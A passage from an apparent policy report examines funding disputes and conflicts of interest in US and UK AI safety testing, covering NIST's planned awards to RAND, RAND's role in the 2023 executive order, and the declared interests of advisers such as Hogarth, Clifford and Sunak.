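Buchanan told the newspaper that he had taken leave from his Georgetown professorship, followed all legal and ethics rules, and "answered only to President Biden and the senior ...". He said Congress had passed the Act to bring academics like him into government, and that President Trump had also used it to hire AI experts.

### How policy staff could affect testing

A fellow in a policy office could influence testing without taking part in it. A licensing law of the kind Blumenthal wanted would probably have needed tests to decide which models were safe enough to license. Fellows who helped draft such a law could have affected which companies had to submit to testing and what the testers looked for.

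Fellows could also affect which dangers an office heard about. Most Horizon fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, so they were better prepared to explain how a model might help someone make a pathogen than how it might discriminate against job applicants. If Congress wrote biological risks into law or funded work on them, an agency's testers would have had to follow those priorities even if they disagreed with them.

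In its budget request for 2025, the Commerce Department asked Congress for 33 more staff at NIST to work on AI research, standards and testing. Senator Ted Cruz complained that the department had not disclosed how many AI staff it already had, which made the request hard for his committee to judge.

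## Awarding research money: NIST, RAND and the complaint from Congress

NIST was short of money and staff when the White House made it central to American AI testing. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave the agency 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines for red-teaming advanced models. It also required NIST to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, particularly in hacking and biology (Federal Register, 2023, section 4). The order could not fund this work, because only Congress can provide the money.

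Three days later, NIST told congressional staff that it planned to pay two outside groups for research on AI safety. It made no public announcement, and in December the leaders of the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, complained in writing. Much of the argument that followed was about RAND, which had helped draft the order and was reportedly one of the two groups.

### From the order to the letter

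The fullest account of the dispute is a Politico story from December 2023, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. It relies partly on Heather Vaughan, spokesperson for Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chair. The table combines the story with NIST's public notices.

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 October | Biden signs the executive order |
| 2 November | NIST publishes a call for members of an AI safety consortium. Its staff tell House Science Committee staff about the two planned awards |
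| 17 November | NIST holds a public session on its new AI Safety Institute and does not mention the awards |
| 11 December | NIST briefs congressional staff and again does not mention the awards |
| 14 December | Six committee members write to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio |
| Later in December | Politico names RAND as one of the groups. NIST replies that "no determinations have been made" |

NIST's silence on 17 November is fairly easy to explain, because it had advertised that day's workshop for organisations interested in the consortium, which did not involve grants (NIST, 2023). Its silence on 11 December is harder to excuse, because congressional staff were the people most likely to expect an update.

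Three Republicans and three Democrats signed the letter, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). They were Lucas; Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat; and the leaders of two subcommittees. They asked NIST for a briefing on how the institute would award and use its funds.

The signatories were not trying to stop the institute. In February 2024 three of them, Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, asked for an extra $10 million to set it up, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens. The Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute* reports that Congress included that amount in its spending legislation for 2024.

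A NIST spokesperson told Politico that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" to support cooperative research. The spokesperson would not say whether NIST staff had mentioned RAND to the committee on 2 November. NIST may have changed its plan after the letter arrived, or committee staff may have mistaken a tentative idea for a firm plan.

It is unclear whether NIST made either award. The lawmakers' statements and the press reports from that winter do not record one, but a grant can go through with no publicity beyond an entry in the federal spending database. The second group's identity is also unknown.

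### The case for thinking it was RAND

The lawmakers did not name the groups that NIST planned to fund. Politico identified RAND from two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and an AI policy professional at a major technology company. The policy professional's industry would be affected by NIST's testing, so that source may have had a stake in who got the money. Later, the story refers to RAND's "nascent partnership with NIST" as if someone had confirmed it.

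RAND was probably one of the groups involved in the planned awards, though nobody said so on the record. In a footnote, the lawmakers cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as a worrying example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. That would have been an odd example to choose if RAND had nothing to do with the awards. RAND did not answer Politico's questions about a partnership, and Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny that it was one of the groups.

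Vaughan also refused to publicly name the other group the committee was worried about, even though the committee was demanding transparency from NIST.

### Three ways to get the research done

An American agency uses a contract to buy something for itself, and a grant or cooperative agreement to support work with a public purpose. In a cooperative agreement, the agency takes a substantial part in the work. NIST could award a grant or cooperative agreement by open competition or give one to a recipient it had already chosen (a sole-source award). It could also work with outsiders through its new consortium without paying them.

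| Route | How NIST chooses | How fast | What the public can see | Can NIST pay the outside group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | It publishes a notice, and reviewers judge the applications | Applications normally stay open for 60 days, and review takes more time | The opportunity and the criteria in advance, then the award | Yes |
| Sole-source award | It picks a recipient and justifies the choice | Potentially a few weeks | Usually only the award, after the decision | Yes |
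| Consortium | Organisations write to NIST and describe what they can contribute | 14 weeks from the call for members to the launch | The call and the membership | No |

Consortium members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Under the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986, an agency can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a CRADA but can't give its partners money. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the agency would admit members on a first-come, first-served basis, and applicants it did not select at first might be able to join later.

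NIST initially asked for letters by 2 December. *Lawmakers Push NIST for Transparency in AI Research Funding* (Riotta, 2023) reported that the agency later extended the deadline to 15 January 2024. The consortium started in February with more than 200 members, according to the Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*. The consortium was the most open of the three routes, but it suited organisations that could afford to work for free, such as AI companies and nonprofits with generous donors. A university laboratory without a grant might have had more trouble joining.

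NIST probably had time for a competition, although it would have been slower than a sole-source award. Under federal grant rules, agencies generally had to accept applications for at least 60 days, and for at least 30 except in urgent circumstances. If NIST had opened a competition on 2 November, a 60-day window would have closed on 1 January 2024, almost seven months before the order's deadline. A 30-day window would have closed on 2 December, the same day as NIST's original deadline for letters to join the consortium.

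Choosing the winners and signing agreements would have taken further weeks or months. The researchers might not have started until spring, which would have left little time to produce anything useful by July. A sole-source award could have given them much of the winter as well. But the argument from urgency was weaker in Washington than in Britain, because NIST had 38 weeks between the order and its deadline, twice as long as the British taskforce had between the appointment of its chair and the Bletchley Park summit.

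RAND could also have received work through one of the four federally funded research and development centres it manages. These are private organisations with long-term agreements to do research for the government, and agencies can often give them work without holding a new competition. There is no public sign that NIST considered this, and Vaughan described the planned awards as grants.

### Was the process improper?

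Riotta quotes the lawmakers as writing that the awards had "no notice of funding opportunity, announced competition, or public posting". They added that the process "differs significantly" from what NIST had told organisations interested in the consortium.

The complaint from Congress seems to have been accurate in mid-December 2023. NIST did not dispute it when Politico asked, and if NIST was still exploring options for a competition, it had not yet opened one. The complaint did not show that NIST had broken any law, because an agency can make a sole-source award if it has adequate grounds. NIST had told committee staff about its plan almost immediately, so it was not hiding the idea from Congress at the start.

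The secrecy was more unfair to other research groups, which had no chance to propose something better or cheaper. Some of them may have spent November deciding what to offer NIST for free, without knowing that it planned to pay two others.

The executive order shows how the government can choose a recipient openly without a competition. Biden directed the Defense Department to sign a contract within 120 days with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, for a study of AI and biosecurity. No other organisation could bid for this work either, but the published order named the recipient and set out what the study had to cover. NIST could have published a similar description of the two awards and invited objections.

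### Was the science weak?

The lawmakers criticized the researchers more harshly than they criticized NIST. They wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from responding to expert criticism. They accused outside groups of routinely hiding "behind secrecy" and failing to provide evidence. They noted that people in the field disagreed about its scope and definitions. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* reported that the lawmakers wanted NIST to avoid funding work that did little to reduce risks or used invalid evaluation methods.

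Senate testimony by Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, is an example of what members of Congress may have been complaining about. He told a subcommittee in September 2023 that AI models could already help nonstate groups carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. His written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), cites no study for this claim. Its only reference to other work is to earlier testimony by RAND's president, Jason Matheny.

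Testimony to Congress is often short and has few references. Alstott had worked in the intelligence community and the White House, and may have known things he could not publish. But senators had no way to check a very serious claim, and in the same testimony he described the science of assessing AI for dangerous capabilities as "still in [its] infancy".

The dispute over peer review was partly about words. *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), a blog's reworded copy of the Politico story, includes RAND's reply that its biosecurity report had been peer reviewed. The copy is a weak source, but the reply fits the standard notice that RAND attaches to its research. For example, the notice in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) states that all RAND research reports undergo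 "rigorous peer review".

RAND arranges this review for reports it publishes itself. In academic peer review, a journal or conference that does not employ the authors chooses the reviewers. RAND's process may be just as demanding, but it is less independent. The lawmakers could therefore be right that the report had no academic peer review, even if RAND was right that experts had reviewed it.

Lack of academic review was a poor reason to refuse funding, however. OpenAI and ARC Evals had also published their 2023 evaluations themselves, and requiring a long list of journal articles would have excluded many of the people who had tested frontier models. NIST could instead have required recipients to publish their methods and submit their work to outside review. An open competition would also have helped, because reviewers would have judged the proposed research before NIST paid for it.

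The anonymous policy professional told Politico that researchers worried about existential risk did not meet the standards of measurement science and used no benchmarks. This may have been fair to say of some of their work, but Biden had told NIST to create benchmarks because good ones did not exist, so the lack of benchmarks was also a reason to fund research.

Rumman Chowdhury, who had joined the British taskforce in October, welcomed the letter. She thought Congress was beginning to notice that people could use scientific language to decide which dangers counted. She and Matheny had both testified at the House Science Committee's June 2023 hearing on AI, published as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so the committee had heard from both camps.

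The lawmakers' disagreement was partly with the White House, because Biden had set the deadline that gave NIST less than nine months. They wrote that developing new sets of evaluations with suitable metrics "could itself take years" and that nobody should rush the work "at the expense of doing it right". Even a fair competition would not have given researchers that much time.

### RAND's part in the order

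Much of what is publicly known about RAND's role comes from another Politico investigation, published on 15 December 2023. Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a 13 September 2024 letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). According to the letter, days before Biden signed the order, Matheny said openly that RAND had helped the White House draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that Alstott and others had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4.

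Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations Alstott made to the Senate. Readers can easily check this by comparing Alstott's testimony with section 4 of the order.

| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 contains |
|---|---|
| Owners of very large computing clusters must report them, secure them and check who is using them for very large computations | Owners must report them. Proposed rules would make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. There is no security standard for clusters |
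| Developers of the most powerful models must protect them from theft, perhaps starting at 10²⁶ training operations | Developers must report how they protect their models, initially above the same threshold. There is no minimum standard |
| Frontier models must undergo independent assessment, and the unsafe ones could be held back | Developers must report their own test results. There is no independent assessment and no power to delay a release |
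| Companies and public bodies get a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No safe harbour |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and equipment must know their customers | The government encourages customer screening |
| Sellers must screen longer pieces of genetic material for danger | The government encourages screening, and federally funded researchers must buy from sellers that follow its framework |

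Section 4 has weaker versions of four of the recommendations and leaves out the main substance of the other two. Cruz therefore exaggerated, although the overlap is large and the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is identical. The overlap does not establish who influenced whom. Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, and may have been recommending measures the White House was already considering.

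The omission of independent assessment matters most for outside evaluators, because such assessment would have created a large and lasting demand for people who could test models. Alstott had compared it, with its tests before, during and after training, to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. A newer executive order, signed in 2026, provides for voluntary national security oversight of frontier models but not for licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

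If NIST did plan to fund RAND, RAND had helped to write the assignment and stood to be paid for carrying it out. American contracting rules generally stop a company that writes the specifications for a product from also supplying it. These rules do not cover grants or advice on an executive order, but the same concern applies, because an adviser can describe a problem in a way that makes its own skills look essential. Section 4 does not mention RAND or reserve any work for it. An open competition would have reduced RAND's advantage from knowing the order so well.

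### Sixteen million dollars in two gifts

Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND made the planned award more controversial. Press and political accounts put the 2023 total at either "over $15 million" or $16 million, and the grant pages are consistent with both. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) records a gift of $5.5 million in April, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another of $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order.

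The grants' stated uses were broader than AI and biosecurity, which is how Politico described them. Matheny spent the April money on a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. The October money supported the same kinds of work, as well as RAND's graduate school and a new centre for studying China. Matheny could spend both gifts at his discretion, so Open Philanthropy did not formally control the projects. It may not have needed to, since Politico counted Matheny and Alstott among the effective altruists, and the foundation said it had been impressed by Matheny's earlier work.

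RAND's revenue is hundreds of millions of dollars a year, mostly from government, so it depended on Open Philanthropy far less than Georgetown's CSET did. The gifts were still large for American AI testing, exceeding the $10 million that Congress provided to set up the AI Safety Institute. Open Philanthropy later gave RAND at least another $16 million, including $6 million for its Technology and Security Policy Center, according to the foundation, and $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025).

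Politico reported that the money drew scrutiny inside RAND as well as outside, but did not say in that story how many employees had objected. RAND's general defence, given in a footnote to Alstott's testimony, is that it avoids conflicts of interest by training its staff, screening projects and requiring disclosure, and that it names the funders of its published research.

These rules are sensible for research reports but less reassuring about the executive order, because wording suggested privately to the White House isn't published research. According to the footnote, testimony isn't a research publication either. Readers of the finished order could not tell from it that RAND had contributed, or who was funding RAND at the time.

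### Senator Cruz's letter to RAND

The complaint had become much more partisan by September 2024, when Cruz wrote a letter accusing RAND of helping the Biden administration censor Americans and of serving large AI companies. Some of the facts in the letter are well documented, but several of its conclusions are not.

| Cruz's claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| RAND helped to draft the order | RAND acknowledged this, but disagreed with Politico about how much it had done |
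| Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 | The grant pages confirm the total |
| Matheny sat on the board of the Horizon Institute, which placed fellows at RAND | Cruz cites Horizon's website |
| The Department of Homeland Security paid RAND for research on misinformation | Cruz cites federal spending records from 2021 and 2022 |
| The order includes all of Alstott's recommendations | The text of section 4 contradicts this |
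| Open Philanthropy is "the charitable arm" of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI | Wrong, since Moskovitz and Tuna provide most of its money |
| Section 4 is a plan to control speech | The text does not support this |

Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy a company's charitable arm, but he could have pointed to a real financial link. The Washington Examiner reports that Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic had grown to roughly $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Matheny had a more direct tie to Anthropic, as a trustee of the body that helps oversee it.

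The parts of section 4 most closely related to speech direct agencies to study ways of labelling and detecting AI-generated content and of preventing AI systems from producing child sexual abuse material, and to issue guidance on labelling the government's own content. They give no one the power to take down what a member of the public has written. Cruz also quoted a RAND paper that suggested legal requirements for basic content moderation, but RAND published it in April 2024, almost six months after Biden signed the order.

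Cruz's questions were more useful than his accusations, because full answers could have settled how much of section 4 RAND had written and whether it had discussed funding with NIST before the order came out. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* lists five requests, including a detailed explanation of RAND's role in the order and a list of its meetings with federal employees between June and November 2023. Cruz also asked which people at RAND another organisation had paid for their work there. But he was in the Senate minority, so he could not compel RAND to answer on his own.

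## Managing the conflicts of interest of advisers and officials

Governments that wanted outside experts had to decide which of their ties to AI companies and donors to accept, and on what terms. They have five main tools, which they usually apply in this order:

| Tool | What the expert does | What it can fix | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Tells the department about investments, jobs and relatives' interests | Officials' ignorance of the tie | The tie itself, which remains |
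| Divestment | Sells the investment | A financial stake in the outcome | Old friendships, former employers and hopes of a future job |
| Recusal | Stays out of certain decisions | Choices about a single company, such as whether to give it a contract | Choices that affect every company, such as which risks to test for |
| Limits on information | Promises not to pass on what they learn | Deliberate leaks | Knowledge that affects their later judgement without their telling anyone |
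| Limits on later jobs | Accepts restrictions for a time after leaving | Lobbying of former colleagues | Most of what happens after the restrictions end |

These measures do little to address a shared outlook. Experts can't get rid of their opinions the way they can sell investments, and an adviser who recused themselves from every question they had views on would be of little use.

### Hogarth's agreement

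Ian Hogarth was an active investor in AI companies when the government asked him to chair the taskforce. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he and Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior civil servant, had gone through every investment he had made, worked out which ones fell within the taskforce's scope, and agreed what he would do about them (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Their agreement took effect on 14 June 2023, four days before the government announced his appointment. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) summarises the terms.

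DSIT decided that four of Hogarth's investments were directly within scope. Anthropic built frontier models that the taskforce wanted to test. Stability AI made the image generator Stable Diffusion and released language models. Conjecture was Connor Leahy's AI safety company, and Lakera sold tools for protecting AI systems from attack. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera.

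The companies were private, so he couldn't sell his shares on a stock exchange, and a sale could take months. So that he wouldn't profit in the meantime, he and DSIT based the price on the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair. For example, he would have received £100,000 for a stake worth £100,000 in June and £150,000 when he sold it. This mattered in Anthropic's case because Amazon announced in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion in the company.

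A fixed price works less well if the shares lose value, because nobody wants to buy them at June's price and the owner has a reason to want the company to recover. If the shares gain value, the buyer gets a bargain. DSIT did not name the buyers in its summary, so outsiders can't tell who benefited.

Hogarth appears to have kept his shares in Stability AI. DSIT said he had "made arrangements" to receive no personal financial gain from them, which might mean, for example, that he had promised any proceeds to charity. It did not explain the arrangements or why he hadn't sold the shares.

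Hogarth sold his stake in Faculty, although DSIT had judged the company to be outside the taskforce's scope. That judgement is hard to understand, given that the taskforce hired Faculty in September 2023. DSIT seems to have considered only whether a company built or secured foundation models, not whether the taskforce might buy from it. DSIT gave no date for the sale, so it is unclear whether Hogarth still owned the shares when Faculty got its contract. If he did, the agreement required him to stay out of the decision.

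DSIT considered his other investments out of scope and did not name them. They may well have been irrelevant, but after the Faculty decision it would be useful to be able to check.

Hogarth was unpaid and remained a general partner of Plural, his venture capital firm, while he did the job. He agreed not to share non-public information with outside interests. He also agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope, and to give up any direct economic interest in them, with an exception for funds in which he was only a passive minority investor. These terms should have stopped him from trading on a particular secret, such as a bad test result for one company's model, but they were less effective at stopping him from using general knowledge. Someone who sees unreleased models learns how fast AI is improving and what governments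 are worried about, which could help an investor judge almost any technology company.

DSIT could have asked Hogarth to leave Plural too, but it might then have had to find another chair. He told the Lords that selling his shares had been "reasonably expensive", and that there was "some definite lunacy" in giving up valuable shares for an unpaid job.

### When the public could read the terms

In June 2023 the UK government described the agreement only in general terms, without naming any companies. On 12 September Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, asked Hogarth about his conflicts of interest. He named no companies in his answer, although Stability AI's head of public policy was on the same panel and had just welcomed his appointment.

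He doesn't seem to have hidden the connection, since the committee's later report cites his own website for his investments. He was also willing to criticize Stability AI. He praised some of its work that afternoon, but told the peers that there was a business strategy behind its free models and that releasing them was "not altruistic".

Stowell told Hogarth that publishing the terms would protect him as much as anybody. He welcomed the idea but thought it made sense to wait until the sales were complete. Stowell wrote to DSIT ten days later. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October, four months after Hogarth's appointment and two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. She said that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, that it was "commercially sensitive", and that she would not publish it. She offered to meet Stowell to discuss it, and said that measures for Hogarth's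 holdings were still being put in place.

DSIT (2024) added his declaration to its website on 18 October 2024, a day short of a year after Munby's refusal and 16 months after the agreement took effect.

Munby had a reasonable case for secrecy while the sales were under way, because buyers can bargain harder with someone they know has to sell. But DSIT's eventual summary contains no prices or buyers' names, so officials could probably have released something similar as soon as the sales were complete.

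### The Lords' findings and the government's reply

The House of Lords committee published its conclusions in *Large Language Models and Generative AI* in February 2024. It had questioned Hogarth in public and Munby in private, and was reassured by how seriously the government took the matter. It found "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and later changes in government policy.

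The peers still objected that DSIT had set no deadline for confirming that Hogarth had done what he promised, and had published too little about the kinds of measures involved. The committee recommended that the government describe such measures for senior AI roles and confirm within six months of an appointment that they were complete. In Hogarth's case, that would have meant a public statement by mid-December 2023.

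The committee was more worried about regulatory capture, which it called a "real and growing" risk. It pointed to lobbying, officials' reliance on a small pool of private experts, and groupthink.

The evidence of regulatory capture consisted mostly of warnings. One came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which feared a "government-protected cartel" of large AI companies and had invested in smaller ones. Another came from Neil Lawrence, whose Cambridge professorship is named after DeepMind, so he was, if anything, speaking against his connections. The committee did not identify any British decision that a company had captured.

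Its proposed remedies went beyond checks on individuals. Departments could appoint people to argue against a policy before ministers adopted it, consult the public on proposed standards and benchmarks, measure effects on competition, and give officials more technical training. These measures take time, but they are more likely than declarations and recusals to counter a shared outlook, because they open the decision to challenge no matter who made it.

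The science secretary replied in April, agreeing that the government should guard against conflicts (Donelan, 2024). She wrote that everyone joining the institute's research unit had to declare them. DSIT then dealt with the conflicts under a process that its permanent secretary had approved. In her paragraph on conflicts, Donelan described existing practice and did not mention a six-month deadline.

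Stowell (2024) was disappointed and wrote that protection against capture had to "go beyond declaring interests". She added that even an unfounded impression of closeness between policymakers and technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust. DSIT began publishing its registers in October, after a change of government. This provided some of the transparency she had wanted but did not address groupthink.

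### What The Citizens documented

In its October 2023 investigation, The Citizens looked at four other people connected with the taskforce. It found some real financial ties but mixed them with much weaker associations.

| Person | Tie that could matter to model testing | Tie with little bearing on it |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Worked at OpenAI until 2021, and may have kept a financial interest | Was living with Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky in 2017 |
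| Matt Clifford | DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had invested in his company, Entrepreneur First | Chaired ARIA, a research agency that the former government adviser Dominic Cummings had championed |
| Yoshua Bengio | Google had committed $10 million to his institute, Mila, since 2016 | Advised ServiceNow, a software company that worked with the NHS |
| David Krueger | Had received $2.34 million from funders linked to effective altruism | Had worked as a freelance career mentor for a nonprofit in the movement |

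The ties in the middle column matter because the taskforce's actions might have benefited or harmed the person or an organisation they depended on. For example, a harsh evaluation of a Google model could in principle have put future donations to Mila at risk. Where Christiano lived in 2017 was relevant to the grant that Open Philanthropy made to OpenAI that year, but nothing the taskforce decided in 2023 could have rewarded him for it.

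Krueger's case is less clear because his funders did not sell AI. The Citizens confused matters by treating effective altruism and "Big Tech" as a combined influence, since a donor who wants more scrutiny of AI companies may want the opposite of what the companies want. The grants were still a reason for caution because Krueger helped plan the taskforce's research.

The Citizens often put its most serious charges as unanswered questions, such as what part someone's connections had played in their appointment. It had a stronger case when it argued that the government should be open about the interests of the whole taskforce as well as the chair's.

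### Two trustees of Anthropic

In 2023 Christiano and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, were trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a closer connection that The Citizens did not mention.

Anthropic created the trust so that investors would not have sole control of the company. The trustees own no shares in the company, but they can appoint a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority, which gives a trustee more say than most shareholders have. Resigning was the simplest remedy, because a trustee has no shares to sell and someone who helps to design tests for frontier models can hardly recuse themselves from everything that concerns Anthropic.

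According to Anthropic, Matheny stepped down as a trustee in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano did so in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute. Senator Ted Cruz treated Matheny as a current trustee in his September 2024 letter, about nine months after Matheny had left.

Cruz would have had a better argument if he had used the correct dates. Matheny was still a trustee in October 2023, when RAND was helping to draft the executive order, which imposed reporting duties on companies such as Anthropic. Christiano was a trustee that autumn while he sat on the British taskforce's advisory board. These conflicts were more direct than most of the ones critics complained about, though they don't show that either man favoured Anthropic.

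### Clifford's 449 companies

Matt Clifford, the vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board, later wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the Labour government that took office in July 2024. His company, Entrepreneur First, invests in start-ups.

DSIT first published his interests on 10 October 2024, the day it answered a freedom of information request for them. In its *Response* (2024), DSIT said it had agreed "comprehensive and robust" measures for his work on the action plan, but did not hold a total of the conflicts it had identified.

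By February 2025, *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (DSIT, 2025) listed about 40 direct shareholdings, including Entrepreneur First and a stake in Faculty that Clifford had since sold. It also listed an investment in a Plural fund and shares in Phasecraft, which Hogarth chaired. Hogarth, the AI Security Institute's chair, and Clifford, the vice-chair of its advisory board, thus had some investments in common, though DSIT saw no conflict between these investments and the institute's work.

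The full list, which Democracy for Sale obtained through another freedom of information request, was much longer. *Revealed* counted interests in almost 500 technology companies, 449 of which Clifford held through Entrepreneur First. He had declared them to DSIT, which had decided not to publish them. Readers of the shorter list could have worked out that he had an interest in Entrepreneur First's investments, but not what those investments were.

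DSIT's published list of Clifford's interests was also incomplete. While he was writing the action plan, Clifford sat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, which ran a £40 million AI investment fund. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that his public declaration omitted this role. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2024) included it, and ARIA had updated that register on the same day that DSIT first published its list. ARIA left out personal shareholdings, which DSIT included, so a reader needed both documents to get a reasonable picture of his interests.

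In January 2025 Clifford became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities, again without pay. His terms were more detailed than the summary of Hogarth's, but mostly let him keep what he owned. He needed permission to make new investments or change the size of his shareholdings in a broad range of AI, computing and digital skills companies. He had to stay out of all public procurement decisions and try to sell his shares in Faculty for no more than they were worth when he signed. He also had to stay out of Entrepreneur First's investment decisions during the job and for ten weeks afterwards, unless the permanent secretary released him.

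Freezing an adviser's investments stops the adviser from trading on what they learn in government, but they can still gain if their advice makes their existing shares more valuable. DSIT prevented this in Hogarth's case by fixing the price. Selling would have been much harder for Clifford, because his main interest was in a firm he had founded. The declaration sets out no terms for his work on the 2023 summit.

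### Sunak's job at Anthropic

Limits on jobs taken after leaving government had their first prominent test in this field when Sunak, who had set up the taskforce as Prime Minister, became a paid part-time adviser to Anthropic. Former ministers had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) before taking such jobs. Its advice on Sunak's role is in *Business appointment application* (2025).

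ACOBA did not think anyone could reasonably see Sunak's job at Anthropic as a reward. He had never met the company one-to-one while in office, although its chief executive had attended his roundtable with AI companies in May 2023. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to the company. The committee was more concerned that he might give Anthropic inside information or unfair access to ministers.

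It advised that, for two years after leaving office, he should not lobby the British government for Anthropic, initiate contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on bids for government contracts. During that period he was to keep to subjects such as strategy and geopolitics, where they did not conflict with his time as Prime Minister. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had set up.

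Sunak had already been out of office for 14 months, so the two-year restrictions covered only about the first ten months of the job. The ban on using privileged information has no end date, but an outsider would find it almost impossible to detect a breach. ACOBA relied on Sunak's account of the job and on written assurances from Anthropic that it would keep him away from lobbying. But ACOBA also pointed out that much of what he knew about AI policy in 2024 would have been out of date by the time he started.

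### Clifford's resignation from ARIA

Clifford joined Anthropic in September 2026 as managing director of international affairs. According to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America. He had stepped down as the Prime Minister's adviser the year before but planned to remain chair of ARIA, the public research funder.

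ARIA was also a customer of Anthropic, The Next Web reports in *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. The business and science department had reviewed the arrangement and agreed safeguards before Clifford started. He was to withdraw from any ARIA business in which a conflict might arise. Anthropic said that ARIA's executives, helped by outside lawyers, had handled ARIA's commercial discussions with Anthropic, and that Clifford had been unable to see them.

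These safeguards suited a dispute over a software licence better than they suited the rest of his job as chair. ARIA funds a good deal of AI research, so its board may learn about promising work before Anthropic's competitors do, and almost any decision about AI funding could affect the company. He was also going to represent Anthropic to governments, including the one that had appointed him to ARIA.

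Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected within days. In the committee's letter to the AI minister of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information reaching Anthropic, and whether the government thought any conflict was too serious for recusal to solve.

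Clifford resigned on 7 September, saying that he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). At the government's request, he agreed to stay until 6 November while it looked for a successor. He would therefore hold both jobs for two months, with what he described as appropriate safeguards.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, asked the department the same day to publish its assessment and the measures it had agreed. In his letter, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he also asked whether ministers would review the rules on moves from senior policy jobs to large technology companies. Sunak and Clifford had both made such a move, as had George Osborne, a former chancellor who works for OpenAI.

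The Next Web found no allegation or evidence that Clifford had done anything improper. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy was concerned that a company that employs someone with detailed knowledge of a government's AI policy may be better placed to resist if that government later wants to be more cautious. This concern applies even if everyone keeps their promises.

Neither MP asked about Clifford's role on the AI Security Institute's advisory board. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) still listed him as the board's vice-chair in January 2026. If he kept that role after joining Anthropic, the conflict was more direct than the one at ARIA, because the institute tests Anthropic's models.

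## Deciding which risks to test

Conflict-of-interest rules could not settle which dangers governments should test for. Critics of the British taskforce suspected outside evaluators of steering it towards the dangers they specialised in. Alternatively, the government may have first decided what to worry about and then looked for people who could test for it. The evaluators' specialities and the order of events help distinguish these accounts.

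### Eleven partners, four themes

The Frontier AI Taskforce planned to open the Bletchley Park summit with ten-minute demonstrations on four areas of risk: misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. It did not say which partners belonged to which area, so the table sorts them by the tasks the Taskforce gave them or, where those were vague, by their specialities.

| Theme | Partners | What they knew about |
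|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Trail of Bits, Gryphon Scientific, RAND, Faculty, Advai | Hacking (Trail of Bits), biological weapons (Gryphon and RAND), safeguards and specialised skills (Faculty and Advai) |
| Societal harm | Collective Intelligence Project | Public influence over technology |
| Loss of human control | ARC Evals, Apollo Research, Redwood Research | Autonomous replication (ARC Evals), deception by models (Apollo), keeping models to their intended goals (Redwood) |
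| Unpredictable progress | No specialist | ARC Evals, Redwood and RAND were to study risks "just beyond the frontier" |
| No single theme | Center for AI Safety, OpenMined | Links with other scientists (Center for AI Safety), shared infrastructure (OpenMined) |

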